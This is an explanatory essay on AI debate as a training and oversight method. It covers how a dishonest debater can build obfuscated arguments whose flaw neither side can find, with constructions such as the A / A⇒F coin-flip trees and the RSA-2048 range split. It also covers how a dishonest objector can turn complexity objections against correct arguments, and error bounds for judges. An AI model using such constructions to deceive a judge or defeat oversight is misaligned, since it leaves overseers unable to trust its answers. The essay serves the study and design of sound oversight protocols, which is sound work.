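# How rules against obfuscated arguments in AI debate can be turned against correct complex ones

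## What is an obfuscated argument, and which rules are meant to stop it?

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who picks the winner. The winner is rewarded, so over many debates both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins, and the hope is that telling the truth wins.

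Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the first version of AI debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so a system can learn it by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. Researchers still use debate for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats it as a source of reward labels, and notes that the case for its safety still rests on assumptions, including some about obfuscated arguments.

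Later versions often give the two debaters different jobs. A proposer gives an answer and an argument for it, and an objector attacks that argument. Either can be the honest debater, who defends a correct answer or attacks an incorrect one. The dishonest debater does the reverse.

### How a weak judge can follow a long argument

A judge can usually check a mistake that someone has pointed out with much less work than it takes to check everything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one. But if a second system points to a few bad lines, a person can read those lines and decide whether they are wrong.

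Sometimes the mistake is too hard to judge in one step, so the debate becomes recursive. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims that together imply it. The objector picks the subclaim it thinks is false, and the proposer splits that one in turn. This repeats until the judge can decide the remaining subclaim.

*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, illustrates this with prime numbers. A dishonest proposer claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. To account for the extra prime, the proposer claims that five of the nine are no larger than 10, and the objector says four. The proposer then claims that two of those five are above 5, and the objector says one. The judge now only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, which contain a single prime, 7, and never has to count the primes up to 20.

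The saving grows with the range. There are about a billion numbers up to 2^30, but thirty halvings reduce them to one, and the judge checks whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to fairly quick computations can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

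Recursion also works on less tidy material. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine a proposer that has written a large software change and an objector that reviews it. The objector says that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input, and the proposer traces through the function step by step. The objector then disputes a single step, saying that a call to an outside library behaves differently. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the objector replies that the production system runs another version. The judge looks up the version and decides the debate without reading the rest of the code.

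This depends on the objector choosing the right branch. Suppose the proposer's answer is false, but at some fork the objector picks a subclaim that is true. Everything below that fork may then be true as well. If so, the debate ends on a small true statement, the judge correctly approves it, and the proposer is rewarded for a false answer. So an honest objector has to know which subclaim is false at every fork, not just that the answer is wrong.

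Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they said that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. Their theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false branch, but real debaters often can't.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The OpenAI team ran into the problem with human debaters. The debates were about short, tricky physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. People who understood the puzzle argued both sides before a judge who did not. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

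In one debate Elizabeth Barnes, one of the researchers, played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was confident that, if no energy is lost, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was pretty sure this argument was wrong but could not say which step was wrong. Because Barnes was playing both sides, the dishonest side was not hiding knowledge of the flaw.

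In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described an obfuscated argument as a long argument for a false conclusion with few flawed steps, which neither debater can locate. The argument is conjunctive, meaning that one bad step among hundreds is enough to make it fail. It is also so large that a random search will probably miss the bad step. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any given step has a small chance of being wrong. Shah and colleagues write that the objector "can do no better than random guessing".

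The dishonest debater in an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the flaw is, so questioning it can't reveal the location. This limits cross-examination, in which one debater questions an earlier copy of the other. The OpenAI team had already introduced cross-examination to stop a dishonest debater from changing its story, and it can expose a debater that shifts its meaning.

### Building one out of coin flips

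Barnes and Christiano give an easy way to construct such an argument in formal logic. The only symbol it needs is ⇒, which means "if … then". X ⇒ Y is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false.

Suppose the proposer has to defend a false claim F. It picks some statement A which, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts two things:

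- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. It is (2) if A is true and (1) if A is false. The objector knows this but still has to guess which one is false, because it does not know whether A is true.

The proposer can now split each half again. For (1) it picks a new 50% statement B, and for (2) another one, C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
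- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The first two imply A and the last two imply A ⇒ F, so all four together imply F. These are the leaves, the statements at which the splitting stops. If A, B and C are independent of one another, the possibilities are:

| A | B | C | The one false leaf | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | (2.1) | 1/4 |
| true | either | false | (2.2) | 1/4 |
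| false | true | either | (1.1) | 1/4 |
| false | false | either | (1.2) | 1/4 |

Exactly one leaf is false in every row, and each leaf is equally likely to be the false one.

The second round of splitting uses a complicated pair of claims so that there is exactly one false leaf, however long the proposer goes on. With this pair, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true and one false. The proposer could instead defend A with the simpler pair B and B ⇒ A, but when A is true and B is false, that would put a false statement underneath a true one and give the objector extra flaws to find.

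After *d* rounds of splitting there are 2^*d* leaves, so an objector that guesses at every split has a 1 in 2^*d* chance of reaching the false one. That is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. At ten rounds, the dishonest proposer wins 1,023 debates out of 1,024. It doesn't have to write out all 1,024 leaves, only the ten splits along the branch that the objector picks.

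The objector could avoid guessing by having every leaf checked, but that would give up the whole advantage of recursion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post, makes this point about a similar case.

A judge who saw (2.2) might reasonably get suspicious, since people don't argue about physics in nested implications. Barnes and Christiano therefore also describe a version for ordinary language. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to be useful if it is false but gets accepted anyway. After many repetitions, either the debater is defending something true, or it has collected enough false premises to easily support a false conclusion.

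It is less clear how often this works outside logic. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but this covers only one kind of question and one small group of people. When a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Brown-Cohen and colleagues still take the result fairly seriously because obfuscation arose naturally in those experiments, and they suspect that training would drift towards it in some settings.

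### The proposed rules

An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can tell that something is wrong but can't show what. The four main proposals for dealing with this are rules that either let the judge decide without being shown a specific flaw or keep such arguments from getting long enough to cause trouble.

- A complexity objection is the claim that an opposing argument is too complex to check and so should not count, made without naming a flaw. A reader of the 2020 post suggested something close to it: the honest debater should open a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated.
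- An unverifiability penalty takes points from a debater for claims that the judge could not verify. It applies whether or not the claims are true.
- A length cap limits how much a debater may write or how many steps an argument may have. Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters for a claim and its supporting argument in each round, and *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, floats a budget of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for each speech, after the time limits in American school debating.
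- A default verdict fixes who wins when the debate does not settle the question, and the side it goes against bears the burden of proof. Barnes and colleagues let an argument stand if the objector could not exhibit a flaw, which put the burden on the objector. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, puts it on the proposer.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can err by accepting an incorrect answer (a false acceptance), which an obfuscated argument is meant to cause, or by rejecting a correct one (a false rejection).

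Theorists define a guarantee against each error. Soundness rules out false acceptances by requiring that false answers do not win. Completeness rules out needless false rejections by requiring that correct answers can win. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, soundness requires that an honest objector can win on average against a dishonest proposer, and completeness requires that an honest proposer with a suitable argument can beat any dishonest objector. Either guarantee is trivial to get alone, because a judge can avoid false acceptances by rejecting every answer, or false rejections by accepting every answer.

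Rejecting a correct answer seems harmless in a single debate, since it leaves the supervisors no worse informed than before, but it can do harm in training, where the verdicts are the reward. If correct answers with long arguments keep losing, a system learns to stop giving them and to prefer answers it can defend briefly. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification small or robust enough to check in this way, so the lost answers may well include ones that people most wanted help with. Irving and colleagues lean toward seeing only false acceptances as dangerous when they write that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." But they also recognized the extreme case, in which debate is useless because the best strategy is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain.

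The symmetry objection is that if a debater can use a rule against an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, a dishonest debater can use the same rule equally well against a correct argument of the same length. The dishonest debater does not need to refute the correct argument, because it can truthfully complain that the argument is long and that the judge has not checked all of it.

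## Why does a correct long argument look the same to the judge?

The symmetry objection assumes that the judge can't tell a correct long argument from an obfuscated one. If obfuscated arguments had a visible feature that correct ones lacked, the judge could reject only those arguments, and a dishonest debater would gain nothing by calling a correct argument obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano looked for such a feature in their own debates and did not find one.

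### Two debates that look alike

Their case rests on two situations. In the first, a dishonest proposer defends a false answer with an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the answer is false, but neither can find the flaw in the argument.

In the other, an honest proposer defends an answer that both debaters know is correct. This argument is just as long and conjunctive, and too large for a random search to find a flaw if there were one. The dishonest objector claims that the argument has enough flaws to fail, but says it can't locate them.

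| | Obfuscated argument | Correct long argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The answer is wrong | The answer is right |
| What the proposer tells the judge | A flaw is unlikely enough that you should trust the argument | The same |
| What the objector tells the judge | A flaw is likely enough that you should not, but I can't locate it | The same |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

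The judge has no access to the first row, and the next two rows are identical, so the only remaining difference is the word "almost" in the last row.

Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the honest debater must be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. When the judge believes this, failing to name a flaw counts heavily against the objector. For example, an objector who says that a ten-line calculation contains a mistake "somewhere" will lose, because the judge knows that any competent person could have found the mistake.

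The honest debater can fail to convince the judge for several reasons. It may be untrue that the opponent would have found the flaw, or it may be true without the honest debater knowing it. Or the honest debater may know it for a reason that doesn't fit into a debate, such as an intuition from having seen many similar arguments.

Geoffrey Irving and others had already pointed out that the best play in a debate might take more computation than real debaters have. The new finding, in 2020, was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose and make it look like honest play. This suggests that dishonest debaters have a fairly general strategy, not one limited to a few odd questions.

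### A proof about a 617-digit number

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The RSA encryption method is secure only as long as such numbers are hard to factor. The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater says yes. It can't name a factor, but it doesn't need to, because a primality test can establish that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. So it runs a test T, reports the result, and proves in two steps that the test is reliable:

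- (1) Lemma L is true.
- (2) Lemma L implies that T is always right when it identifies a number as composite (not prime).

The dishonest debater says no. It picks some number X and also argues in two steps:

- (1) No prime below X divides RSA-2048.
- (2) No prime above X divides it either.

It chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two claims are about equally likely to be true.

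Taken literally, this split lets the honest debater work out which claim is false. RSA-2048 is a product of two different primes, so one of them lies below its square root and the other above. If X is below the square root, claim (2) must be false, and if X is above it, claim (1) must be false. We can fix this by changing claim (2) to say that there is no prime factor from X up to the square root. The two claims still imply that the number is prime, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Now exactly one claim is false, and with a well-chosen X neither debater has any idea which.

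The honest debater can reply only that one of the two claims must be wrong, since its own proof is good. If it could reliably tell which one, it could factor RSA-2048 by following the false claim down through about a thousand halvings of the range to a prime factor.

But the dishonest debater can give the same reply to the honest proof. It can tell the judge that it doesn't know whether (1) or (2) is the bad step, but is sure that one of them is. If the debate keeps splitting either argument, it ends at a small statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

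Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause problems in a real debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor in a huge range would be only weak evidence that there is none. The judge could also learn to distrust any argument that works by dividing a range nobody can search.

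A reader of the post asked why the judge could not just check every step of the honest proof. For this number, a judge with a computer can. The judge can use a theorem of Fermat's, which says that if N is prime and *a* is not a multiple of N, then *a*^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Any other remainder means that N is composite. The proof of the theorem takes less than a page, and a computer can work out the remainder in a fraction of a second, with about two thousand squarings. The honest argument is therefore small enough to search, so the example does not meet one of the conditions it is meant to illustrate.

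If every honest argument were short enough to write out in full, nobody would need debate. As Barnes and Christiano note, both sides could write out their whole proofs, and an AI model trained to imitate a human checker could check them. Another reader suggested a similar scheme, in which the debaters first write up their full arguments and then quote each other's unsupported passages. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Debate was supposed to do more, since the original theorem covered arguments exponentially longer than the debaters could write out.

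The example also requires that the two debaters can't factor the number. If they could, the honest one would name the false half every time and win. We can be less sure that factoring is hard than we could in 2020. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of a smaller challenge number, of 896 binary digits, which Weis factored with Anthropic's AI, Claude. In November 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported progress against keys of 1,024 binary digits but called keys of 2,048 secure. In December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods. Two days earlier, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption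 Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) noted that no AI company had publicly announced an algorithm that cracks RSA. It would be rash to call factoring intractable on this record, but the example only requires that it be too hard for these two debaters.

### What honest arguments looked like in the physics debates

The two kinds of argument were harder to tell apart in the physics puzzles that Barnes and Christiano used. They drew three dishonest arguments, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, as trees. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are together supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, answering "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to imply that something speeds up.

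An argument tree has a flaw if some node doesn't follow from the ones below it, or if some dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. There seemed to be no easy way to find the flaw without reading every node. At the early forks, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake.

For comparison, they also drew parts of the trees for two honest arguments. The tree for a puzzle called "Switch" had around 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded, so the full argument would have more than 60. The tree for "Three bergs" had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Spelling out the reasons for these correct answers to a layperson takes dozens of steps, even though the puzzles are short.

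The leaves were no easier to judge. In "Switch", the debaters' largest disagreement about any leaf was whether its probability was about 100% or 96%. Both agreed that every leaf was very probably true, so the judge had to decide whether it was certain or merely likely. Barnes and Christiano report that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which they think is probably unreasonable to ask.

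The 99% figure arises because the debaters' probabilities were scored logarithmically. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%. If the leaf is true, the honest debater gains ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04, over its opponent. If the leaf is false, it loses ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.69. It outscores its opponent on average only if the judge gives the leaf a probability above 3.69/(3.69 + 0.04), which is about 98.9%.

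The judges should rarely have been 99% sure of a step in a hard physics problem, because they were selected to be careful people who had trouble with easy ones. The team recruited them online and, after some early judges were inattentive, kept only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Small doubts also compound when an argument needs every step to be right. If a dishonest objector could sustain a 4% doubt at each of 30 independent steps, the whole argument would look only 29% likely to be right (0.96^30). With a 1% doubt per step, it would look 74% likely. The 29% figure is somewhat pessimistic because 4 points was the widest gap at any leaf, but the full tree also had more than 30 nodes, which would lower the figure.

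"Three bergs" also shows that a correct answer can come with an argument that isn't quite correct yet. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one node, because whoever built the tree had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages could support it. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part to cover every force on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air. So the "always correct" in the last row of the table is an idealisation, and when a judge finds a bad step in a real argument, the conclusion may still be true.

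### Features that might give an obfuscated argument away

An honest argument often doesn't reflect how anyone came to believe its conclusion, so a judge can't reliably use that feature to identify an obfuscated one. A dishonest debater starts from an answer and picks subclaims to suit it. But an expert who has solved many similar puzzles may see at a glance that the buoyancy of air makes no difference to an iceberg. In a debate, the expert has to either justify that instinct to a layperson or work through the forces without it, and either way the argument differs from the expert's original thought.

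Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident about far more questions than they can settle with a written argument, if they must write it in a reasonable time and it must make a layperson who checks every step 90% confident too. An expert's concepts make an argument compact, but the expert may trust those concepts because of long experience that the judge doesn't share. A judge who rejected every argument that didn't match the debater's own thinking would reject much of what experts know.

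The honest trees were also long, and one bad step would ruin the whole argument, just as in the false ones. The symmetry objection applies to any rule that counts these properties against an argument, because the rule penalizes correct arguments along with false ones.

In the debate about the ball, the honest debater spread its doubt evenly over the components of the argument, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. A reader of the post suggested that this pattern might be a sign of obfuscation. But the pattern comes from the objector, and a dishonest objector can spread its doubt just as evenly over a correct argument.

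An expert may still find an obfuscated argument suspicious as a whole. The reply to the same reader acknowledged this but noted that the argument only has to avoid looking suspicious to the judge. The expert might be suspicious because, after many physics problems, one approach feels messy and another feels clean. The reader had proposed a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated, but such a debate handles this kind of knowledge badly. Debate is designed to check reasoning step by step, and the expert's knowledge comes from noticing patterns across many cases.

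### Is this peculiar to physics?

The same reader found the result surprising and wondered whether it held only in physics, since the dishonest argument in the RSA example had been easy to recognise. Nobody had evidence from another field. Barnes and Christiano mention that mathematicians have accepted some incorrect proofs for years, so capable people can miss a flaw even in a subject with strict standards. But the people who wrote those proofs believed them, so the proofs don't show that a debater can produce such an argument on demand for whatever answer it has to defend.

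The lack of a systematic test on outside experts matters less than it might seem. The two debaters in training are usually equally capable, often copies of one system, so the claim would stand even if a stronger expert spotted the mistake. The relevant test is whether an opponent of equal ability can find the mistake in a similar amount of time. If such opponents usually could, the physics trees would be ordinary bad arguments whose mistakes one small group had failed to find. According to the reply to the reader, tests on people may also understate the danger, because AI models might be better than humans at building these arguments.

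Debaters also used obfuscation in debates without a fixed structure, where the sides exchanged free text, but it was less clear how much it helped them there. A dishonest debater in free text can already be ambiguous, misread its opponent on purpose or steer attention away from its weak points. The structured rules had removed most of those options, but obfuscation still worked.

### A limit on every verdict rule

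A standard result in statistics gives the exact limit on how well a judge can tell nearly identical debates apart. The transcript is everything the judge sees: the argument, the objections and the results of any checks. Let P(t) be the probability of transcript t when the argument is correct and Q(t) its probability when the argument is flawed. A verdict rule assigns each transcript a probability a(t) that the judge accepts the argument.

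The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two cases look. To compute it, take all the transcripts that are more likely in the correct case than in the flawed one, and add up the differences P(t) − Q(t). The result is 0 if the two cases look exactly the same and 1 if no transcript can occur in both. For any verdict rule,

false acceptance rate + false rejection rate ≥ 1 − TV.

The proof takes a few lines:

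- The false rejection rate is the probability of rejecting in the correct case, which is 1 − Σ P(t)a(t).
- The false acceptance rate is the probability of accepting in the flawed case, which is Σ Q(t)a(t).
- Their sum is therefore 1 − Σ a(t)(P(t) − Q(t)).
- The judge wants the last sum to be as large as possible. Since a(t) lies between 0 and 1, the best choice is to accept whenever P(t) is greater than Q(t) and to reject otherwise. The sum then equals TV, and no other choice makes it larger.

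If a correct long argument and an obfuscated one look exactly the same to the judge, the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to at least 100%, however cleverly the judge reads the transcript. A judge who accepts everything wrongly accepts all the obfuscated arguments, one who rejects everything wrongly rejects all the correct ones, and one who flips a coin gets half of each kind wrong.

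### The 1,000-step example

Suppose a conjunctive argument has 1,000 steps and either no flaw or exactly one (an argument with many flaws is easier to catch). The judge can check 50 steps and always recognises a flaw in a step it checks. Neither debater knows where the flaw is, so if there is one, it is equally likely to be in any step. The flawed and correct arguments look the same in every other respect.

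If the argument is correct, all 50 checks pass. If it is flawed, the 50 steps include the bad one with probability 50/1,000, or 5%, and all the checks still pass the other 95% of the time. The total variation distance between the two cases is therefore 5%, so the judge's two error rates add up to at least 95%. Choosing the 50 steps differently doesn't help, because every step is equally likely to contain the flaw.

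A judge who finds the flaw will of course reject. What remains is to decide what to do after 50 clean checks:

| After 50 clean checks, the judge | False acceptances | False rejections | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| always accepts | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| accepts half the time | 47.5% | 50% | 97.5% |
| accepts one time in 19 | 5% | 94.7% | 99.7% |
| always rejects | 0% | 100% | 100% |

To get false acceptances down to 5% without rejecting any correct arguments, the judge would have to check 950 of the 1,000 steps.

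These figures assume a judge who never mistakes a good step for a bad one, and the physics judges are very unlikely to have been that accurate. If the judge instead wrongly sees a flaw in one of every hundred correct steps, fifty checks of a flawless argument will raise at least one false alarm 39.5% of the time. A judge who rejects an argument after any alarm would therefore reject 39.5% of flawless arguments, while still accepting 57.5% of flawed ones. The lowest possible sum of the two error rates rises from 95% to 97%.

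The bound applies to much of what a rule against obfuscation might do. Any policy for turning a transcript into a verdict is a choice of a(t), whether the judge upholds complaints about complexity, sides with the proposer when in doubt or demands more certainty. The policy determines how the 95% is split between the two errors but can't reduce the total.

Letting the debaters say more doesn't help if honest and dishonest debaters would say the same things. The honest objector to the flawed argument writes that there must be a mistake it can't find. The dishonest objector to the correct argument can copy that complaint word for word, and the proposer can give the same answer to both. Longer transcripts therefore leave the distance between the two cases at 5%.

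A rule therefore avoids the symmetry only if it makes the judge see something different for flawed arguments than for correct ones. The condition about expected flaws might provide such a difference. Suppose an honest objector could find the flaw in a flawed argument 90% of the time, and the judge could check any single step that an objector points to. A dishonest objector to a correct argument could only name a good step, which the judge would check and clear, or name none. The judge would then see a real flaw in 90% of the flawed arguments and in none of the correct ones. The total variation distance would be 90%, and the error rates could add up to as little as 10%, even though the argument has 1,000 steps and the judge reads only one of them.

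## What happens when either debater may object that an argument is too complex to check?

A complexity objection lets a debater challenge an argument it distrusts but can't find a flaw in. Either debater may raise one against the other's argument. If the judge upholds the objection, the argument no longer counts, and a proposer with no other argument loses.

To rule on the objection, the judge only has to decide whether the argument is so complex that failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that there is none. If the argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 50, the objection succeeds whether or not any step is wrong.

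The objection that an argument is too complex to check works equally well for an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument and a dishonest debater facing a correct one. Raising it takes one sentence, but the proposer can't answer it without taking the judge through more steps than the judge has time for.

A complexity objection can also leave a debate undecided when both sides have arguments of their own. In the 2019 format of Barnes and colleagues, both debaters argued for an answer and attacked the other's argument, partly because honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack. If each side had a long argument and the judge upheld complexity objections against both, the judge would have no more reason to choose either answer than when the debate began. That would help a debater who was otherwise going to lose, and the team had already listed forcing a draw among the dishonest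 strategies that worried them.

### The same words from both sides

The objector's complaint is usually some version of "there is a flaw, but I can't find it". It contains more than one claim, and the claims differ in how far the judge can check them:

| The objector's claim | Honest objector, flawed argument | Dishonest objector, correct argument |
|---|---|---|
| This argument is too long for you to check | True | True |
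| I can't point to a flaw in it | True | True |
| It contains a flaw | True | False |

The judge can confirm the first claim by counting steps and has no reason to doubt the second. Only the third claim distinguishes the two objectors, and the judge needed the debate to find out whether it is true.

In the discussion under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski (2020) gives a small example. One player argues that 2 + 2 is 4, because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The other argues that 2 + 2 is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2. When the first player asks which of its own claims is wrong, the second replies that it doesn't know. It says that the first player's argument may be huge when spelled out in full, but must contain a mistake because the two arguments give different answers. It then invites the first player to find the mistake in the second player's argument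 instead.

The mistake is the claim that 2 + 3 = 6. But the second player can defend that claim with another false sum, and keep going until the debate runs out of time. Demski notes that the first player can be sure of winning only if the rules make the second player attack one of the first player's own claims.

### Requiring the objector to name a flaw

The obvious repair is therefore to ignore any objection that doesn't identify a bad step. This solves the 2 + 2 case, since the correct argument there is three sums that a judge can check. A dishonest objector to a correct 1,000-step argument would also fail, because any step it named would be correct.

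The honest objector to an obfuscated argument will usually fail too. If it has to name one of the 1,000 steps, it can only guess, and it will be right once in 1,000 debates. Letting the judge check 50 steps at random would work better, but would find the flaw only 5% of the time. The repair amounts to the default verdict that Barnes and colleagues started with, and obfuscated arguments were the problem with that verdict.

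The duty to find an error could also fall on the proposer instead of the objector. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the objector assign probabilities to the proposer's subclaims, and the proposer must point out an error in those probabilities.

### A second debate about the first

A second debate, about whether the argument is obfuscated, would give the judge more to examine than a bare complaint. Barnes agreed, in a reply under the post by Barnes and Christiano, that this was the obvious next step. But the honest debater may have only an expert's intuition to offer, and the judge can't tell a real intuition from a pretended one. For this kind of knowledge, Barnes pointed to imitative generalisation, a separate line of research on supervising what a model has learned from patterns in data.

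The second debate is also somewhat circular. An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion by definition, so to prove that an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater has to prove that its conclusion is false, which it was already trying to do.

The debaters could argue about a narrower question, which is whether a competent opponent would have found a flaw by now if there were one. If the judge were convinced that the answer is yes, the correct argument would win. But for a physics argument with 60 parts, the answer depends on how good these particular debaters are at finding this sort of mistake, and explaining that to a layperson could take another long argument, which a dishonest debater can also obfuscate. The honest debater would then have to object that the second argument is too complex to check, which calls for a third debate.

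Barnes and Christiano did use second-level questions for a different problem. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, and the honest debater, who had to pick one claim to dispute, had no false claim to choose. Barnes and Christiano therefore let the debaters argue in each round about which answer that round's claims supported. This use is more promising than applying the questions to obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater who sees a misleading implication can explain it, whereas neither debater can see the problem in an obfuscated argument.

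### Charging for objections

An honest objector believes the argument has a flaw, while a dishonest one believes it has none, so the honest one should be more willing to bet that a check will find a flaw. If objecting carries a penalty, it may be possible to set the penalty so that only the honest objector will accept it.

The 2020 rules of Barnes and Christiano already included a related charge, called a recursion payment. At the end of each round, both debaters said whether they would give up a little of their score to go deeper into the argument. If neither would, the debate ended. If only one would, that debater chose which branch to follow, and if both would, one of them was picked at random to choose. The payments were meant to stop a dishonest debater from keeping the debate away from any claim the judge could decide by asking the same question over and over. A former competitive debater,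 commenting in 2026 on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, proposes the payments again, this time to counter a critic who saves its best point for the last speech. The other side could then give up some score for one more round and answer the point.

Recursion payments don't help against obfuscation, because an honest objector would pay at every fork and still have to guess which branch to follow. A debater who paid to make a complexity objection would instead get a random check of the whole argument.

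In the 1,000-step example, the objector stakes *s* points and the judge checks 50 steps at random. If any of them looks wrong, the judge upholds the objection and the objector wins *g* points. Otherwise, the objector loses its stake. Suppose the judge always recognises a real flaw but also wrongly faults 0.1% of sound steps.

- If the argument is correct, all 50 steps pass with probability 0.999^50, or 95.1%. The judge upholds the objection 4.9% of the time.
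- If the argument has one flaw, the 50 steps miss it 95% of the time, and they then all pass 95.1% of the time. Both happen in 90.4% of cases, so the judge upholds the objection 9.6% of the time.

An objector who gains *g* with probability *p* and otherwise loses a stake *s* has an expected gain of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*s*. This is positive when *s* is less than *gp*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.051*g* for objections to the correct argument and 0.107*g* for objections to the flawed one. Any stake between these two figures deters the dishonest objector and leaves the honest one with an expected gain. At a stake of 0.08*g*, for instance, the honest objector gains 0.024*g* on average and the dishonest one loses 0.027*g*.

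How much room there is between the two figures depends on the judge's accuracy and the length of the argument:

| Steps in the argument | Sound steps wrongly faulted | Upheld if correct | Upheld if flawed | Stakes that deter only the dishonest objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 0% | 5% | Up to 0.053*g* |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 0.051*g* to 0.107*g* |
| 1,000 | 1% | 39.5% | 42.5% | 0.65*g* to 0.74*g* |
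| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 4.879% | 4.884% | 0.05130*g* to 0.05135*g* |

With a million steps, the gap nearly disappears. Fifty checks find the flaw only once in 20,000 debates, so nearly every successful objection is a false alarm, and false alarms are as common for correct arguments as for flawed ones. Whoever set the stake would also need to know the judge's error rate almost exactly. If it were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the dishonest objector's limit would move by ten times the width of the gap.

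Even at 1,000 steps, the penalty for objecting solves only part of the problem. It prevents the 4.9% of false rejections of correct arguments, but the judge still accepts 90.4% of flawed arguments because its checks usually miss the flaw. Rejecting every argument that draws an objection wouldn't fix this. Only honest debaters object under the penalty, but if every objection succeeded, dishonest debaters would start objecting again.

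### When staying silent means losing

All of this gives an objector that says nothing a score of zero. In an ordinary debate, an objector that says nothing loses.

Suppose that a debater who stays silent loses *c* points, and let *s* now be everything the objector loses when its objection fails. Objecting is then better than silence whenever *s* is less than (*pg* + *c*)/(1 − *p*). If a debater loses as many points in a defeat as it gains in a win, so that *c* equals *g*, the dishonest objector will object at any *s* below 1.10*g*, and the honest one at any *s* below 1.21*g*. Values of *s* between these two thresholds still deter only the dishonest objector, but they are all greater than *g*, so a failed objection has to lose the debater more points than staying silent would.

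A game that can only be won or lost has no such outcome. The dishonest objector loses for certain if it keeps quiet and wins 4.9% of the time if it objects, so it objects every time. Barnes and colleagues noticed the same incentive in their own rules, under which a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should make any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success. The commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols* similarly points out that conceding makes no sense for a debater unless the rules reward it.

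One way to ensure that the objector loses nothing by staying silent is to reward it only for its bets, regardless of who wins the debate. The judge could then reject any answer that drew an objection, because the objector would gain nothing from the rejection. At a stake of 0.08*g*, the objector would do best to object whenever it was more than 53% confident that the argument was flawed. In effect, it would be reporting its belief about the answer, which the judge can't see in the transcript.

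I would expect this to be hard to train, or at any rate slow.

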